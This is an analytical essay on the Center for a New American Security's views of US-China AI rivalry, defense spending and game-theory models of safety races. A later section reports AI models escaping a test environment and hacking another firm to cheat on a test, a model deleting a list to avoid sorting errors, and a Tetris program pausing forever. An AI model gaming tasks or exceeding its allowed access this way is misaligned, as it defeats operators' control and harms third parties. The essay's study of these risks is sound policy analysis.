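# The Center for a New American Security on AI rivalry and the race to the bottom on safety

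## What CNAS argues and who speaks for it

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a foreign policy and national security think tank in Washington, DC. Its chief executive is Richard Fontaine, and its 2024 revenue was about $14 million, according to InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*. Its best-known writer on the AI rivalry between the United States and China is Paul Scharre, the executive vice president. Scharre holds that the two countries are not in an AI arms race, but that their competition is still dangerous because each side may put systems into use before testing them properly so as not to be beaten. CNAS writers also urge Washington to keep its lead over Beijing, meaning the margin, in time or capability, by which the best American AI is ahead of the best Chinese AI, which seems at first to conflict with Scharre's warning.

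### The argument in four steps

Scharre set out the case most fully in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), an article for the *Texas National Security Review* that CNAS posted on its own site on June 29, 2021. In outline it runs:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a missile.
2. Countries are competing to adopt it, but the competition is not an arms race, because military spending on AI is far too small.
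3. Rivals who believe they are in a race may still cut testing short and field unsafe systems.
4. Countries should therefore go on competing, but change how they compete.

The comparison with electricity undercuts the phrase "arms race", since most private investment in AI has nothing to do with weapons. But it also suggests that countries have a strong reason to compete. Scharre's example is the industrial revolution. In 1790 China produced roughly a third of the world's manufactures and Europe about a quarter, but by 1900 Europe's share was 62 percent and China's was 6 percent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land. A country that adopts a general-purpose technology late can lose a great deal even if no rival starts an arms race, and Scharre does not suggest that falling behind in AI would be harmless.

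Scholars of war define an arms race as a rivalry in which two or more states raise military spending or forces abnormally fast in response to each other. Scharre does not apply the term to AI because spending is too low. He cites an estimate that AI research and development came to roughly 0.7 percent of Pentagon spending in fiscal year 2020. He prefers the term "security dilemma", which the political scientist Robert Jervis gave its standard definition in 1978: a situation in which steps one state takes for its own security reduce the security of others. Following another political scientist, Charles Glaser, Scharre notes that making a rival less secure is not necessarily bad, since it may deter the rival from attacking. It becomes a problem when the rival responds and both end up worse off.

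Scharre thinks the speed of AI could bring that about. If one military hands more decisions to machines to react faster, others feel they must do the same, and at some point commanders can no longer control the fighting or stop it. He compares this to stock markets, where automated trading has contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators can temporarily halt trading, but states have no regulator above them that could halt the fighting.

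Scharre also fears a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which rivals cut testing and safeguards to avoid being beaten, leaving them all exposed to accidents. This could happen without a surge in spending, because a program with a small budget can cut testing time as easily as one with a large budget. It is therefore consistent for him to deny that there is an arms race and still fear accidents. Someone who thinks he is wrong about the arms race has, if anything, more reason to share that fear.

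In *Killer Apps* (2019), an earlier essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Scharre argued that "the perception of a race" could lead a government to cut corners. He imagined a government developing an AI system that could break into an adversary's computer networks without detection. The first country to deploy such a tool would gain a huge advantage, so a government that suspected its rival of building one might stop testing early and deploy its own, even if the rival was nowhere near finishing. Scharre therefore told officials to tone down their talk of an arms race, which he thought could easily become self-fulfilling.

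The 2021 article repeats the advice about rhetoric but puts more emphasis on a simpler motive, the wish to field a capability before a competitor does. Calmer speeches could slow the rush if mistaken beliefs cause it. But if the rival really is close and being first brings an advantage, calmer speeches will do little, and governments would need firmer measures, such as testing rules that hold under pressure or an agreement that binds both sides.

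### Why testing is the weak point

TEVV is the Pentagon's shorthand for test, evaluation, verification and validation, the checks a military system should pass before use. Roughly, testers run the system and judge its performance, verify that it meets its written specification, and validate that it does what its users need in realistic conditions. If engineers wrote a program's rules themselves, testers can compare its behavior with those rules.

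A machine learning system derives its rules from examples and stores them as a huge set of numerical settings that no engineer can read as instructions. Testers can confirm that it gave the right answer in the cases they tried, but they have much less evidence about what it will do in cases unlike its training data. War is full of such cases, and an enemy will create some of them on purpose.

Scharre draws here on JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. In 2017 JASON reported to the Pentagon that deep neural networks, the layered systems behind most recent progress in AI, were immature in reliability, maintainability and similar qualities. The group doubted that existing AI was "immediately amenable to any sort of software engineering validation and verification". Two years later, in a review ordered by Congress, the RAND Corporation found the Pentagon's TEVV "nowhere close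 to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". Scharre had these judgments to rely on in 2021, but they are years older than today's models and cannot establish how good testing is now.

Scharre grants that militaries have reasons to be careful. They want equipment that survives rough conditions, and will accept more bulk or weight to get it. But they also tolerate accidents. From 2006 to 2020, more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war, and accidents of all kinds made up nearly 32 percent of deaths in the forces. Scharre reasons that an institution used to such losses may accept an unreliable AI system if it expects an advantage from it, and that with a new technology it may not know how unreliable the system is. He infers this from general habits. He had no case of a military rushing an AI system into service and suffering harm as a result,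 and his nearest examples were conventional aircraft programs and civilian self-driving cars.

### Competing differently

Scharre writes that a country can admit the risks of military AI without having to give it up, just as it can admit the risks of nuclear weapons without having to disarm alone. He wants Washington to commit money and senior officials' attention to testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), to be as open about its testing processes as secrecy allows, and to stop making claims about an "AI arms race". He especially values costly signals, such as spending on safety research or test facilities, because they convince other governments more than a statement of principles does. He also hopes for codes of conduct and other joint measures with rivals, though he concedes that Russia and China may not take part in good faith.

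One side can do most of this work alone, but if testing slows a military down and it fears being slow, why would it test more while its rival tests less? Scharre replies that a system that does what its users intend is a strength in the long run, even if it takes longer to develop. If he is right, the race to the bottom is largely an error of judgment, and better-informed officials can avoid it. But if a year's delay could decide a war, each side has a sound reason to skimp on testing, and telling officials about the risks will not remove that reason. The 2021 article takes the hopeful view but does little to prove it.

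### Whose views these are

Scharre is a former Army Ranger who served in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to his publisher, Penguin Random House. He then worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where he led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, according to the *Paul Scharre Bio* (2023) on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's website. CNAS's biography of him lists two books, *Army of None*, on autonomous weapons, and *Four Battlegrounds*, on AI and power. His warning about untested systems is not the usual view among his peers. Scharre acknowledged this to TIME, saying that "the national-security establishment tends to prioritize staying ahead of competitors".

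Formally, nobody speaks for CNAS. Daniel Remler's *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the dangers of Chinese AI, includes the organization's rule that it "does not take institutional positions on policy issues" and that its publications reflect only their authors' views. Staff apply the rule to official filings too. Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) stated that the views were their own in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, their response to a government request for comment.

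The authors differ, for instance over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks. Some CNAS reports examine how AGI would affect the balance of power, while a commentary that CNAS reposted from The Center Square (2025) criticized AI labs for messaging that feeds a sense that AGI is imminent. Still, "CNAS argues" is a fair shorthand for a group of colleagues who read one another's drafts. Remler thanks Scharre for comments, as do Hayum and his co-authors and CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025). Most of them work in a program that aims, according to Remler's report, to "secure America's edge in emerging technologies, while managing potential risks".

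Grants from Open Philanthropy and the Carnegie Corporation of New York helped pay for the 2021 article. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, has for years funded work on catastrophic risks from AI, and under its new name it supports the CNAS project described in *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*. This funding is a better explanation for why CNAS has people working on the question than for what they conclude. A skeptical reader may give less weight to a writer's warnings about AI accidents when the funder shares that worry, but the same funder also paid for *Red Lines*, which is about the threat from China, and CNAS states that it keeps sole editorial control.

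### From faulty weapons to uncontrolled models

Since 2019, CNAS writers have come to fear a wider range of harms and to count more kinds of competitors. A CNAS report of May 2018 had already listed AI systems with pathogens, computer viruses and radiation as shared dangers that other countries might release by accident. In *Killer Apps*, published a year later, the competitors were governments, and the feared event was the failure of an untested weapon or hacking tool. Scharre wrote that "there's no need to fear a robot uprising" and that the real threat would come from humans.

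In 2021, CNAS wrote mainly about competition between militaries and the danger of an accident that might start or widen a war. Humans might lose control of the fighting, but only because commanders had handed decisions to machines to act faster.

By July 2023, eight months after the release of ChatGPT, the focus had shifted to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. CNAS's *Sharper* (2023), a collection of its experts' work, discussed them at length. In one piece, Scharre wrote that power was concentrating in the few large technology companies that could afford to train such models, and that "no one knows how to reliably make them safe". He also kept making his military argument. In an interview that CNAS posted on December 17, 2025, he still rejected the label "arms race". In Rodriguez's summary of the conversation, the real contest was an "adoption competition"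 over which organizations could put the technology to use.

Companies became a central concern in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into another firm. Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan (2026), two of Scharre's colleagues, responded with *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot*. They worry about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. In their example, a model assigned to prevent sorting errors in a list found that deleting the list would guarantee there were none. In a more capable system, the same fault could lead to loss of control, where AI systems act against their operators' intent in ways the operators cannot stop or reverse. Loss of control is now one of five mechanisms in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), part of CNAS's work on great-power rivalry, and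 the subject of Ben Hayum's November 2026 report, *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*.

This is partly a reversal. No human directs models that break into a company to cheat on a test, so the line about the threat coming from humans no longer covers the case, even though the models are not staging an uprising. Scharre described the same kind of fault in 2019, and his examples included a Tetris-playing program that learned to pause the game forever so that it could not lose. He saw it as a sign that the technology was unreliable. His colleagues now see such behavior, in far stronger systems, as a danger in its own right.

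The 2026 essay describes the same competitive pressure as the older argument, but among companies rather than armies. Scanlon and Egan expect leading American companies to spend more than $700 billion on AI infrastructure that year, and describe them as racing to release models and win market share to justify the spending. They warn that "racing dynamics" could discourage the slow research that alignment needs. They propose, among other remedies, that antitrust authorities issue guidance allowing companies to work together on alignment in good faith, a measure that would not apply to armies. A company racing for market share may also be watching an American competitor more closely than a Chinese one, in which case much of the pressure would remain even if relations between Washington and Beijing improved.

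## Is it an arms race? Definitions and military spending

Scharre takes his definition of an arms race from the political scientist Michael Wallace (1979), whose *Arms Races and Escalation* examined whether a serious dispute between major powers is more likely to end in war if they have been arming against each other. Wallace defined an arms race as "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays of two or more nations". The growth had to come from military competition rather than domestic causes, and the rivals had to be roughly comparable in strength, with foreign and defense policies that depended heavily on each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race, it exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25.

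Wallace scored each dispute by fitting a smooth curve to each side's spending and multiplying the two growth rates. Two powers whose spending grows at 4.5 percent score about 20, and two at 10 percent score 100. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71. *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (Sample, 1997) recounts that critics thought both the index and the choice of disputes were flawed. When Paul Diehl redid the count in 1983, war followed 3 of 13 arms races and 9 of 73 disputes without one, a gap small enough to be chance. *Simple tests for arms races war* (2025), a review of the debate, calls Wallace's conclusions "far too stark", but Sample's many later tests found that arms races and escalation to war tend to occur together. The label "arms race" therefore implies a prediction of war, though a weak one, which is some reason to use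 it strictly.

### A share is not a growth rate

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre grants that the United States and China arguably meet Wallace's conditions about comparable strength and interdependent policies, so his denial that they are in an arms race rests on spending alone. He cites a Bloomberg Government analysis that found about $5 billion for AI research and development, or 0.7 percent, in a fiscal 2020 U.S. defense budget of more than $700 billion.

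This argument is incomplete because Wallace measured how fast total military spending grew, whereas Scharre reports how much of the total went to AI. AI's share could be small even if the total budget were growing very fast or AI spending were doubling every year.

Raising the growth of a $700 billion budget from 5 percent to 10 would take another $35 billion, which is seven times everything Bloomberg Government counted as AI research. So AI could hardly have caused an arms race by itself in 2020. The United States and China might still have been in a general arms race of which AI was a small part, but AI's 0.7 percent share is not evidence either way.

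Scharre made a similar argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Citing Bloomberg again, he put AI at about 1 percent of defense spending and said, "That's not an arms race. That's not even a priority." Judging by spending, he thought the Pentagon's real priority was the Joint Strike Fighter. He called the contest an "adoption competition" because he expects both militaries to have access to roughly the same technology. The best American labs may be six to twelve months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but that lead matters little when the US military is, by his estimate, at least five years and perhaps ten behind the frontier in adopting AI.

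### American budgets since 2025

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has since moved much closer to Wallace's threshold. The totals below are in billions of dollars and come from the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026). The growth rates are calculated from those totals.

| | Fiscal 2025, actual | Fiscal 2026, enacted | Fiscal 2027, requested |
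|---|---|---|---|
| Regular annual ("discretionary") budget | 848.3 | 857.6 | 1,100.0 |
| One-time ("mandatory") and supplemental money | 13.6 | 151.5 | 350.0 |
| Total | 861.9 | 1,009.1 | 1,450.0 |
| Growth in the regular budget | | 1.1% | 28.3% |
| Growth in the total | | 17.1% | 43.7% |

If inflation runs at 3 percent, the total grew by about 14 percent in real terms in 2026 and would grow by about 40 percent in 2027, both of which are arms-race rates. The Department of War compares the plan with Ronald Reagan's build-up against the Soviet Union. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) puts research and weapons purchases at 52.2 percent of the budget, compared with 43.2 percent in 1984.

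Most of the 2026 growth, however, came from one-time money that Congress passed through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple Senate majority approve budget bills. The $350 billion for 2027 depends on another reconciliation bill. In late October 2026, *FY 2027 Defense Funding* (Daniels, 2026) still listed both regular funding and reconciliation as unfinished business for Congress after the midterm elections. If Congress approves only the regular request, the total will be 9 percent above 2026, or about 6 percent after inflation, which is below Wallace's threshold.

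The bill described in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* provides nearly $1.1 trillion in regular funds, including nearly $69 billion that the administration had requested as one-time spending. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts the defense budget at 3.22 percent of GDP, well below the Cold War average, and the committee complains there that earlier requests failed to keep up with inflation. This counts somewhat against the label "arms race", since Scharre describes arms races as taking "ever-greater shares of national treasure".

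The table may also overstate the pace because it shows budgets, while Wallace measured outlays. The Pentagon may take years to spend the money that a budget allows it to commit, and it describes its largest AI and drone items as multi-year investments.

### How much of it is AI

The 2027 request includes $58.5 billion, or 4 percent of the total, for AI and for the command networks meant to link the military services. The share is higher when drones are counted. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion for AI and autonomy in the one-time funding alone, about 7 percent of the whole request. That $102.5 billion includes $53.6 billion for drones and defenses against them and $46 billion for government-owned AI computing.

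Some of the growth rates are very large but mean little. Funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). That is a 24,070 percent increase, but it starts from a comparatively small amount, and only $1 billion of the new sum is in the base budget.

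Comparing requests for the same category is more useful. The Pentagon first published a separate figure for autonomous systems for fiscal 2026, when it requested $13.4 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. For 2027 it asked for $54 billion, four times as much. The AI computing program has no earlier figure for comparison because it received nothing in 2025 or 2026, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*.

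The new money for computing and the increase for autonomous systems total about $87 billion, or between 8 and 9 percent of the 2026 budget. In 2020, AI spending was too small to push the Pentagon past Wallace's threshold, but if Congress granted the full 2027 request, AI and autonomy would come close to doing so on their own.

Without the one-time money, the line for AI and command networks falls to at most $12.5 billion, about 1.1 percent of the regular budget, which is close to Scharre's figure. Even his remark about the Joint Strike Fighter still holds, since the Senate bill has about $14 billion for the plane. Whether AI is a side item or one of the Pentagon's largest investments depends on a bill that had not passed by late October.

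These shares are all rough because many drones are flown by human pilots and carry little AI, and the command networks include ordinary communications equipment. Bloomberg Government's $5 billion covered only research and development, so it is not strictly comparable with the 2027 figures. The spending is also hard to count, as Sherman (2025) shows in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*.

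### China, and the reasons for the growth

Whether there is an arms race also depends on China's spending. China's announced defense budget rose by 7.2 percent in 2025, the same rate as in each of the two years before. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which tries to include spending that the official budget omits, estimated that China's military spending rose 7 percent in real terms in 2024, to about $314 billion. By these figures, China's military spending is growing faster than Wallace's norm but more slowly than his threshold. China does not publish a total for military AI.

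Wallace's index could still classify the United States and China as being in an arms race, because it multiplies the two countries' growth rates in military spending. An American rate of 14 percent and a Chinese rate of 7 percent give a score of 98, nearly the same as for two countries whose spending grows 10 percent each. But Wallace smoothed his rates so that a single jump would count for less, and the American jump follows years of slow growth.

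The rise in spending must also come from the rivalry, and the evidence for that is mixed. The one-time request for 2027 includes about $30 billion to repair barracks and other facilities. The Senate committee justifies its bill by citing Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China, along with American munitions stocks, which fighting in 2026 showed to be low. The AI money fits Wallace's condition better than most of the budget does, because the Department of War says it is building its own AI data centers "to win the AI arms race".

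Scharre was right about 2021, but his argument is not enough for 2026. The United States has begun to increase military spending at an arms-race rate, and it wants AI to be a large part of the increase. China has not matched that increase, and the fast growth has not lasted enough years to be called a trend. If Congress passes the $350 billion and Beijing responds with increases above 10 percent, Scharre would have more reason, under his own definition, to use the term he rejects, "arms race."

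### Why Scharre prefers the security dilemma

Jervis's security dilemma can arise at any level of military spending. Glaser argues that a state in this dilemma is sometimes right to arm even though its rival will arm in response, and that at other times restraint or arms control would serve it better.

Scharre describes two ways both sides can lose. They may spend a great deal and end with the same balance of power as before, the familiar problem with an arms race. Or their competition may make war itself worse. Germany's interest in chemical weapons in the First World War came partly from fear of what France was developing, and the competition increased suffering on both sides without giving either a significant advantage. Military budgets would not show this second kind of loss. Scharre mainly fears that AI will make wars harder to control, so the security dilemma suits his argument better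 than a definition based on spending.

AI may also worsen the dilemma by making a rival's strength harder to judge. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that governments can count a rival's ships and aircraft but cannot easily learn whose software for coordinating drones is better without fighting. A government that cannot tell how far behind it is may well assume the worst.

Almost any two armed rivals are in a security dilemma to some degree, so it is much harder to show that the term doesn't apply than it is with Wallace's. Applying it also doesn't show whether AI is more dangerous than missiles or submarines. And the term fits poorly when one side wants to take territory. In the same interview, Scharre said that the key question about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan is whether Xi Jinping thinks he could get away with it. If Scharre is right, some American military advantage prevents a war, and the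 purpose of the policy is to make Beijing less confident.

Scharre does see a traditional arms race emerging in nuclear weapons. He attributes China's build-up partly to American drones, satellites and other systems that make Beijing fear for its arsenal. AI could therefore contribute to an arms race by making one side's missiles easier to find, even if nobody spent much on AI.

### An arms race in speed

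Scharre accepts one other use of "arms race", from biology, where predators and prey, or males competing for mates, keep adapting to each other in "an unstable runaway escalation". The fox gets faster, so the rabbit does too, and neither is better off. Scharre's fear that militaries will automate just to keep up with each other fits this pattern, and he calls it an "arms race in speed". In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' "Terminators" made decisions faster than humans could, even if the decisions were bad.

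In the 80,000 Hours interview, he guessed that militaries might use small swarms of drones in 15 to 20 years, and that something like machine-speed war might take 30 or 40. Missiles and aircraft still need time to cross long distances, whatever is guiding them. He expects attackers and defenders in cyberspace to give up control much sooner.

A similar forecast about cyberspace has already proved wrong. David Edelman, a cyber diplomat in the Obama administration, recalled in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) that fifteen years ago people expected governments would have to make every decision "at network speed". Instead, Washington has kept the right to respond when and how it chooses, often outside cyberspace. Edelman expects AI to strain that approach more than earlier cyber tools did. Still, the precedent suggests that fast weapons do not automatically lead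 to fast decisions about war, and Scharre offers no measure of speed that would show whether his race has begun.

### Is there any AI race at all?

Scharre denies that countries are in an AI arms race but concedes that they "may very well be in a technology race" to adopt AI across their economies. He again uses industrialization as the precedent. From 1830 to 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialized early, but grew by only 7 percent in Russia, which did not. He expects the larger gains from AI, like those from industrialization, to come from civilian uses.

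Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, thinks the word "race" obscures the difference between two projects. American labs are each trying to reach AGI first, while Chinese leaders, whom Chan describes as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", want AI in factories, hospitals and government offices. Edelman largely agrees, and suspects that American officials often bring up the race to justify policies they have already chosen. But he thinks racing is a real political and economic imperative in China, more so than in the United States.

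Countries with different goals can still compete, and if Scharre is right that militaries compete over adoption, the Chinese project is the one that fits his description. A country that puts ordinary AI into every factory and headquarters may gain more military power than one that builds a better model but leaves it in the laboratory. Chan's contrast is a good reason to doubt that both countries are pursuing AGI, but a weaker reason to doubt that they are competing.

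In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) object that a race needs a finish line and AI has none. They add that knowledge leaks, so the leader's advances also help its rivals. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own four months later. Seeing that the approach worked had been enough to redirect OpenAI's competitors. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make advanced chips have lasted for decades, but those depend on factories and craft knowledge that are much harder to copy.

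AI competition has no finish line, but neither did the Anglo-German naval race before 1914, which is one of Scharre's standard examples of an arms race. The point about leaks is stronger, because leaks reduce the advantage of coming first. It would be much weaker if AI could improve itself so quickly that a small lead kept growing. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let others catch up. Like Scharre, they also worry about the language of a race. They think it leads each government to see the other's investment as hostile, and so helps create the security dilemma it is meant to describe.

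A critic of Scharre could instead argue that private spending has made "race" the right word. Chan cites estimates that American spending on data centers and computing will reach $1 trillion or more in 2027. That is about as much as the Pentagon's budget for 2026. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race".

Scharre's reply, that most of this money has nothing to do with weapons, was easier to defend in 2021. The Pentagon now gives its staff commercial models through a service called GenAI.mil and plans to offer them the latest models from the top American labs. So money that a company spends training a chatbot can also improve military planning or intelligence work.

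Even so, private spending does not meet Wallace's conditions. It is lopsided. Edelman thinks the free cash flow of Nvidia, Apple, Google and Amazon probably exceeds what the Chinese Communist Party can put toward AI. The motive also doesn't fit an arms race between states. Chan thinks the spending comes from American labs competing with one another to reach AGI first, and that the talk of a race with China grew out of that competition.

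## Theory: when competition leads rivals to cut safety

Scharre's argument about a race to the bottom is in prose, and whether it holds depends on quantities that prose can leave vague, such as how much time a side saves by skipping tests and how bad it thinks losing would be. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have built game-theory models that put numbers on these quantities. The models cannot predict what the US or Chinese government will do, but they show what has to be true for competition to make a careful government neglect safety.

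### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two equal rivals are each developing a powerful AI system, and each decides whether to test it carefully or cut corners. Whoever finishes first wins. The winner's system has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster that ruins both sides if the winner was careful, and a 20 percent chance if the winner cut corners. When both make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a side that cuts corners while its rival is careful wins 80 percent of the time.

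Each side values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe win by its rival somewhere in between, with a lower value the more hostile the two sides are. The table shows one side's average payoff. For example, if both are careful and the rival's win is worth 0.3, the payoff is 0.98 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3), or about 0.64.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Rival's win worth 0.3 | Rival's win worth 0.7 |
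|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Cuts corners | Careful | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Careful | Cuts corners | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Cuts corners | Cuts corners | 0.52 | 0.68 |

When the rival's win is worth 0.3 to each side, a side does better by cutting corners whether its rival is careful (0.70 against 0.64) or not (0.52 against 0.39). Both therefore cut corners and get 0.52, though each would get 0.64 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Scharre's hope that better-informed officials can avoid the race does not apply here, because both sides already know the odds.

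When the rival's win is worth 0.7, each government does best by matching its rival's choice, whether that is taking care or cutting corners. Mutual care and mutual corner-cutting are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. Which one they end up in depends on what each side believes about the other. With these numbers, care is the better choice if a government thinks its rival is at least 39 percent likely to be careful. A government that wrongly expects corner-cutting will cut corners itself, which gives its rival a good reason to do the same. Scharre's warning about "the perception of a race" and his advice to tone down the rhetoric and be open about testing both fit this case well.

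The example stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the rival's win is worth more than 0.51, and above 0.85 care is the best choice whatever the rival does. It is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only if each side thinks a disaster is less than about twice as bad as losing, with both measured as the drop from a safe win. A government might well think that about an accident with an autonomous weapon, but it is hard to see why it would think that about human extinction.

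Katzke and Futerman (2025) use a similar comparison in *The Manhattan Trap* to argue that a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, is a "trust dilemma", in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, calculates when this becomes true if the choice is between building superintelligence and not building it. If W is the value of winning and D is the harm from disaster, a mutual halt becomes stable once the chance of disaster exceeds W/(W + D). For someone who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10 percent.

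That formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose, because nobody loses if both sides halt. Scharre wants countries to keep competing, but more carefully. One side can still lose even if both are careful, so the fear of losing can still push them to cut corners.

### Hostility, the number of rivals and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of the problem. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. A less capable team can therefore compensate by taking fewer precautions, and the smaller μ is, the more risk-taking matters relative to capability. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes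 a disaster.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In the worked example above, enmity was first 0.7 and then 0.3.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ. Each extra win is worth s × e to the team, but the cut also raises the risk of disaster in the one race in n that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(e × n), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. Safety therefore falls with more enmity (e) or more teams (n).

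The model has two other versions, one where each team knows only its own capability and one where every team knows all teams' capabilities. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's formulas for μ = 2, where the range of skill is twice the range of safety.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
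| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The percentages mean little, since nobody knows the real value of μ. The direction of the changes is more informative, especially the surprising result that knowing teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. A leader that can see every team's capability needs only enough of a margin to discourage the runner-up, and Armstrong and colleagues show that its safety level will equal its lead divided by enmity. With enmity at 1, a leader ahead by a tenth of the safety range will choose only a tenth of full safety, and the race will end in disaster nine times out of ten. Teams that know nothing about capabilities cannot react to a close race in this way, because they cannot tell that they are nearly tied.

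A later paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024), is less one-sided. It finds that learning about a rival may lead states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, or harder if they discover they are close. It also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage in performance greatly improves the odds of winning. Scharre thinks both militaries will have access to roughly the same AI and that governments cannot easily judge each other's software. On this theory, equal access makes corner-cutting more likely, but the difficulty of judging a rival's software may reduce it.

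Economists disagree about whether adding rivals makes a race more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the industry puts more of it into speed, and the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe rises. But in an earlier paper, Polborn (2025) found that additional players reduce recklessness, and that the danger comes from having at least two. The disagreement matters more for companies than for the United States and China, since in both papers two rivals are enough to create the danger.

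The model of firms also explains why people who fear a technology might build it anyway. Above a certain number of competitors, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by someone else, so it may as well stay in and try to win. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, if a firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. That supports Scharre's preference for costly signals.

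### Leaders and laggards

The two rivals in the worked example have been equal so far. Suppose instead that one is ahead. The leader wins 90 percent of the time when both make the same choice and 70 percent of the time when only the trailing rival cuts corners. A rival's win is again worth 0.3.

The laggard still cuts corners, because doing so gives it a payoff of 0.45 instead of 0.36. The leader now stays careful anyway, because care gives it 0.758 and cutting corners 0.744. Since the careful leader usually wins, the total risk of disaster is 7.4 percent, compared with 20 percent when the rivals were equal. CNAS writers use a version of this argument when they urge Washington to stay ahead.

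But the leader stays careful only by a thin margin. If a rival's win is worth less than about 0.21, the leader cuts corners too and the risk returns to 20 percent. A lead can also raise the risk when the two sides are less hostile. If a rival's win is worth 0.6, equal rivals who trust each other can both stay careful, with a risk of only 2 percent. If one of them has the lead, the other has little chance of winning by careful means and cuts corners, which raises the risk to 7.4 percent. A lead makes this race safer only when the two sides are hostile enough that equals would cut corners, but not so hostile that the leader would too.

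*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a paper by researchers associated with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), presents a more detailed model. Two states compete over a risky technology across many periods. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. It also decides each period whether to deploy the technology or wait and, if it deploys, how powerful a version to use. A more powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. More knowledge makes any given version safer, and at the third level the risk is gone. A state that waits may therefore be able to deploy more safely later, but its rival may deploy first.

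Each state gets 0 for winning, −1 for a disaster and −e for losing, where e is enmity and is always below 1. Higher enmity never makes this race safer. The effect of a lead depends on both enmity and the laggard's technology. When enmity is moderate, or when the laggard's technology is too poor to give it a real chance, the laggard waits, and the race becomes more dangerous if it catches up. When enmity is high and the laggard's technology is fairly good, the laggard deploys whatever it has, and catching up makes it more cautious because it can then compete with something it understands better. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race, where the one likely to cheat is just far enough behind to need a shortcut. Runners who are neck and neck have too much to lose by cheating, and those far behind have given up.

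This seems to contradict the worked example, in which a lead made a hostile race safer. In that example a lead changed only the odds of winning, but in the GovAI model the laggard also understands the technology less, so the systems it deploys in desperation are more likely to fail. Which model applies to China depends on whether Chinese developers are behind in safety knowledge as well as in capability. If they are, an American lead could leave Beijing willing to deploy systems that it would have handled better if the two countries were level.

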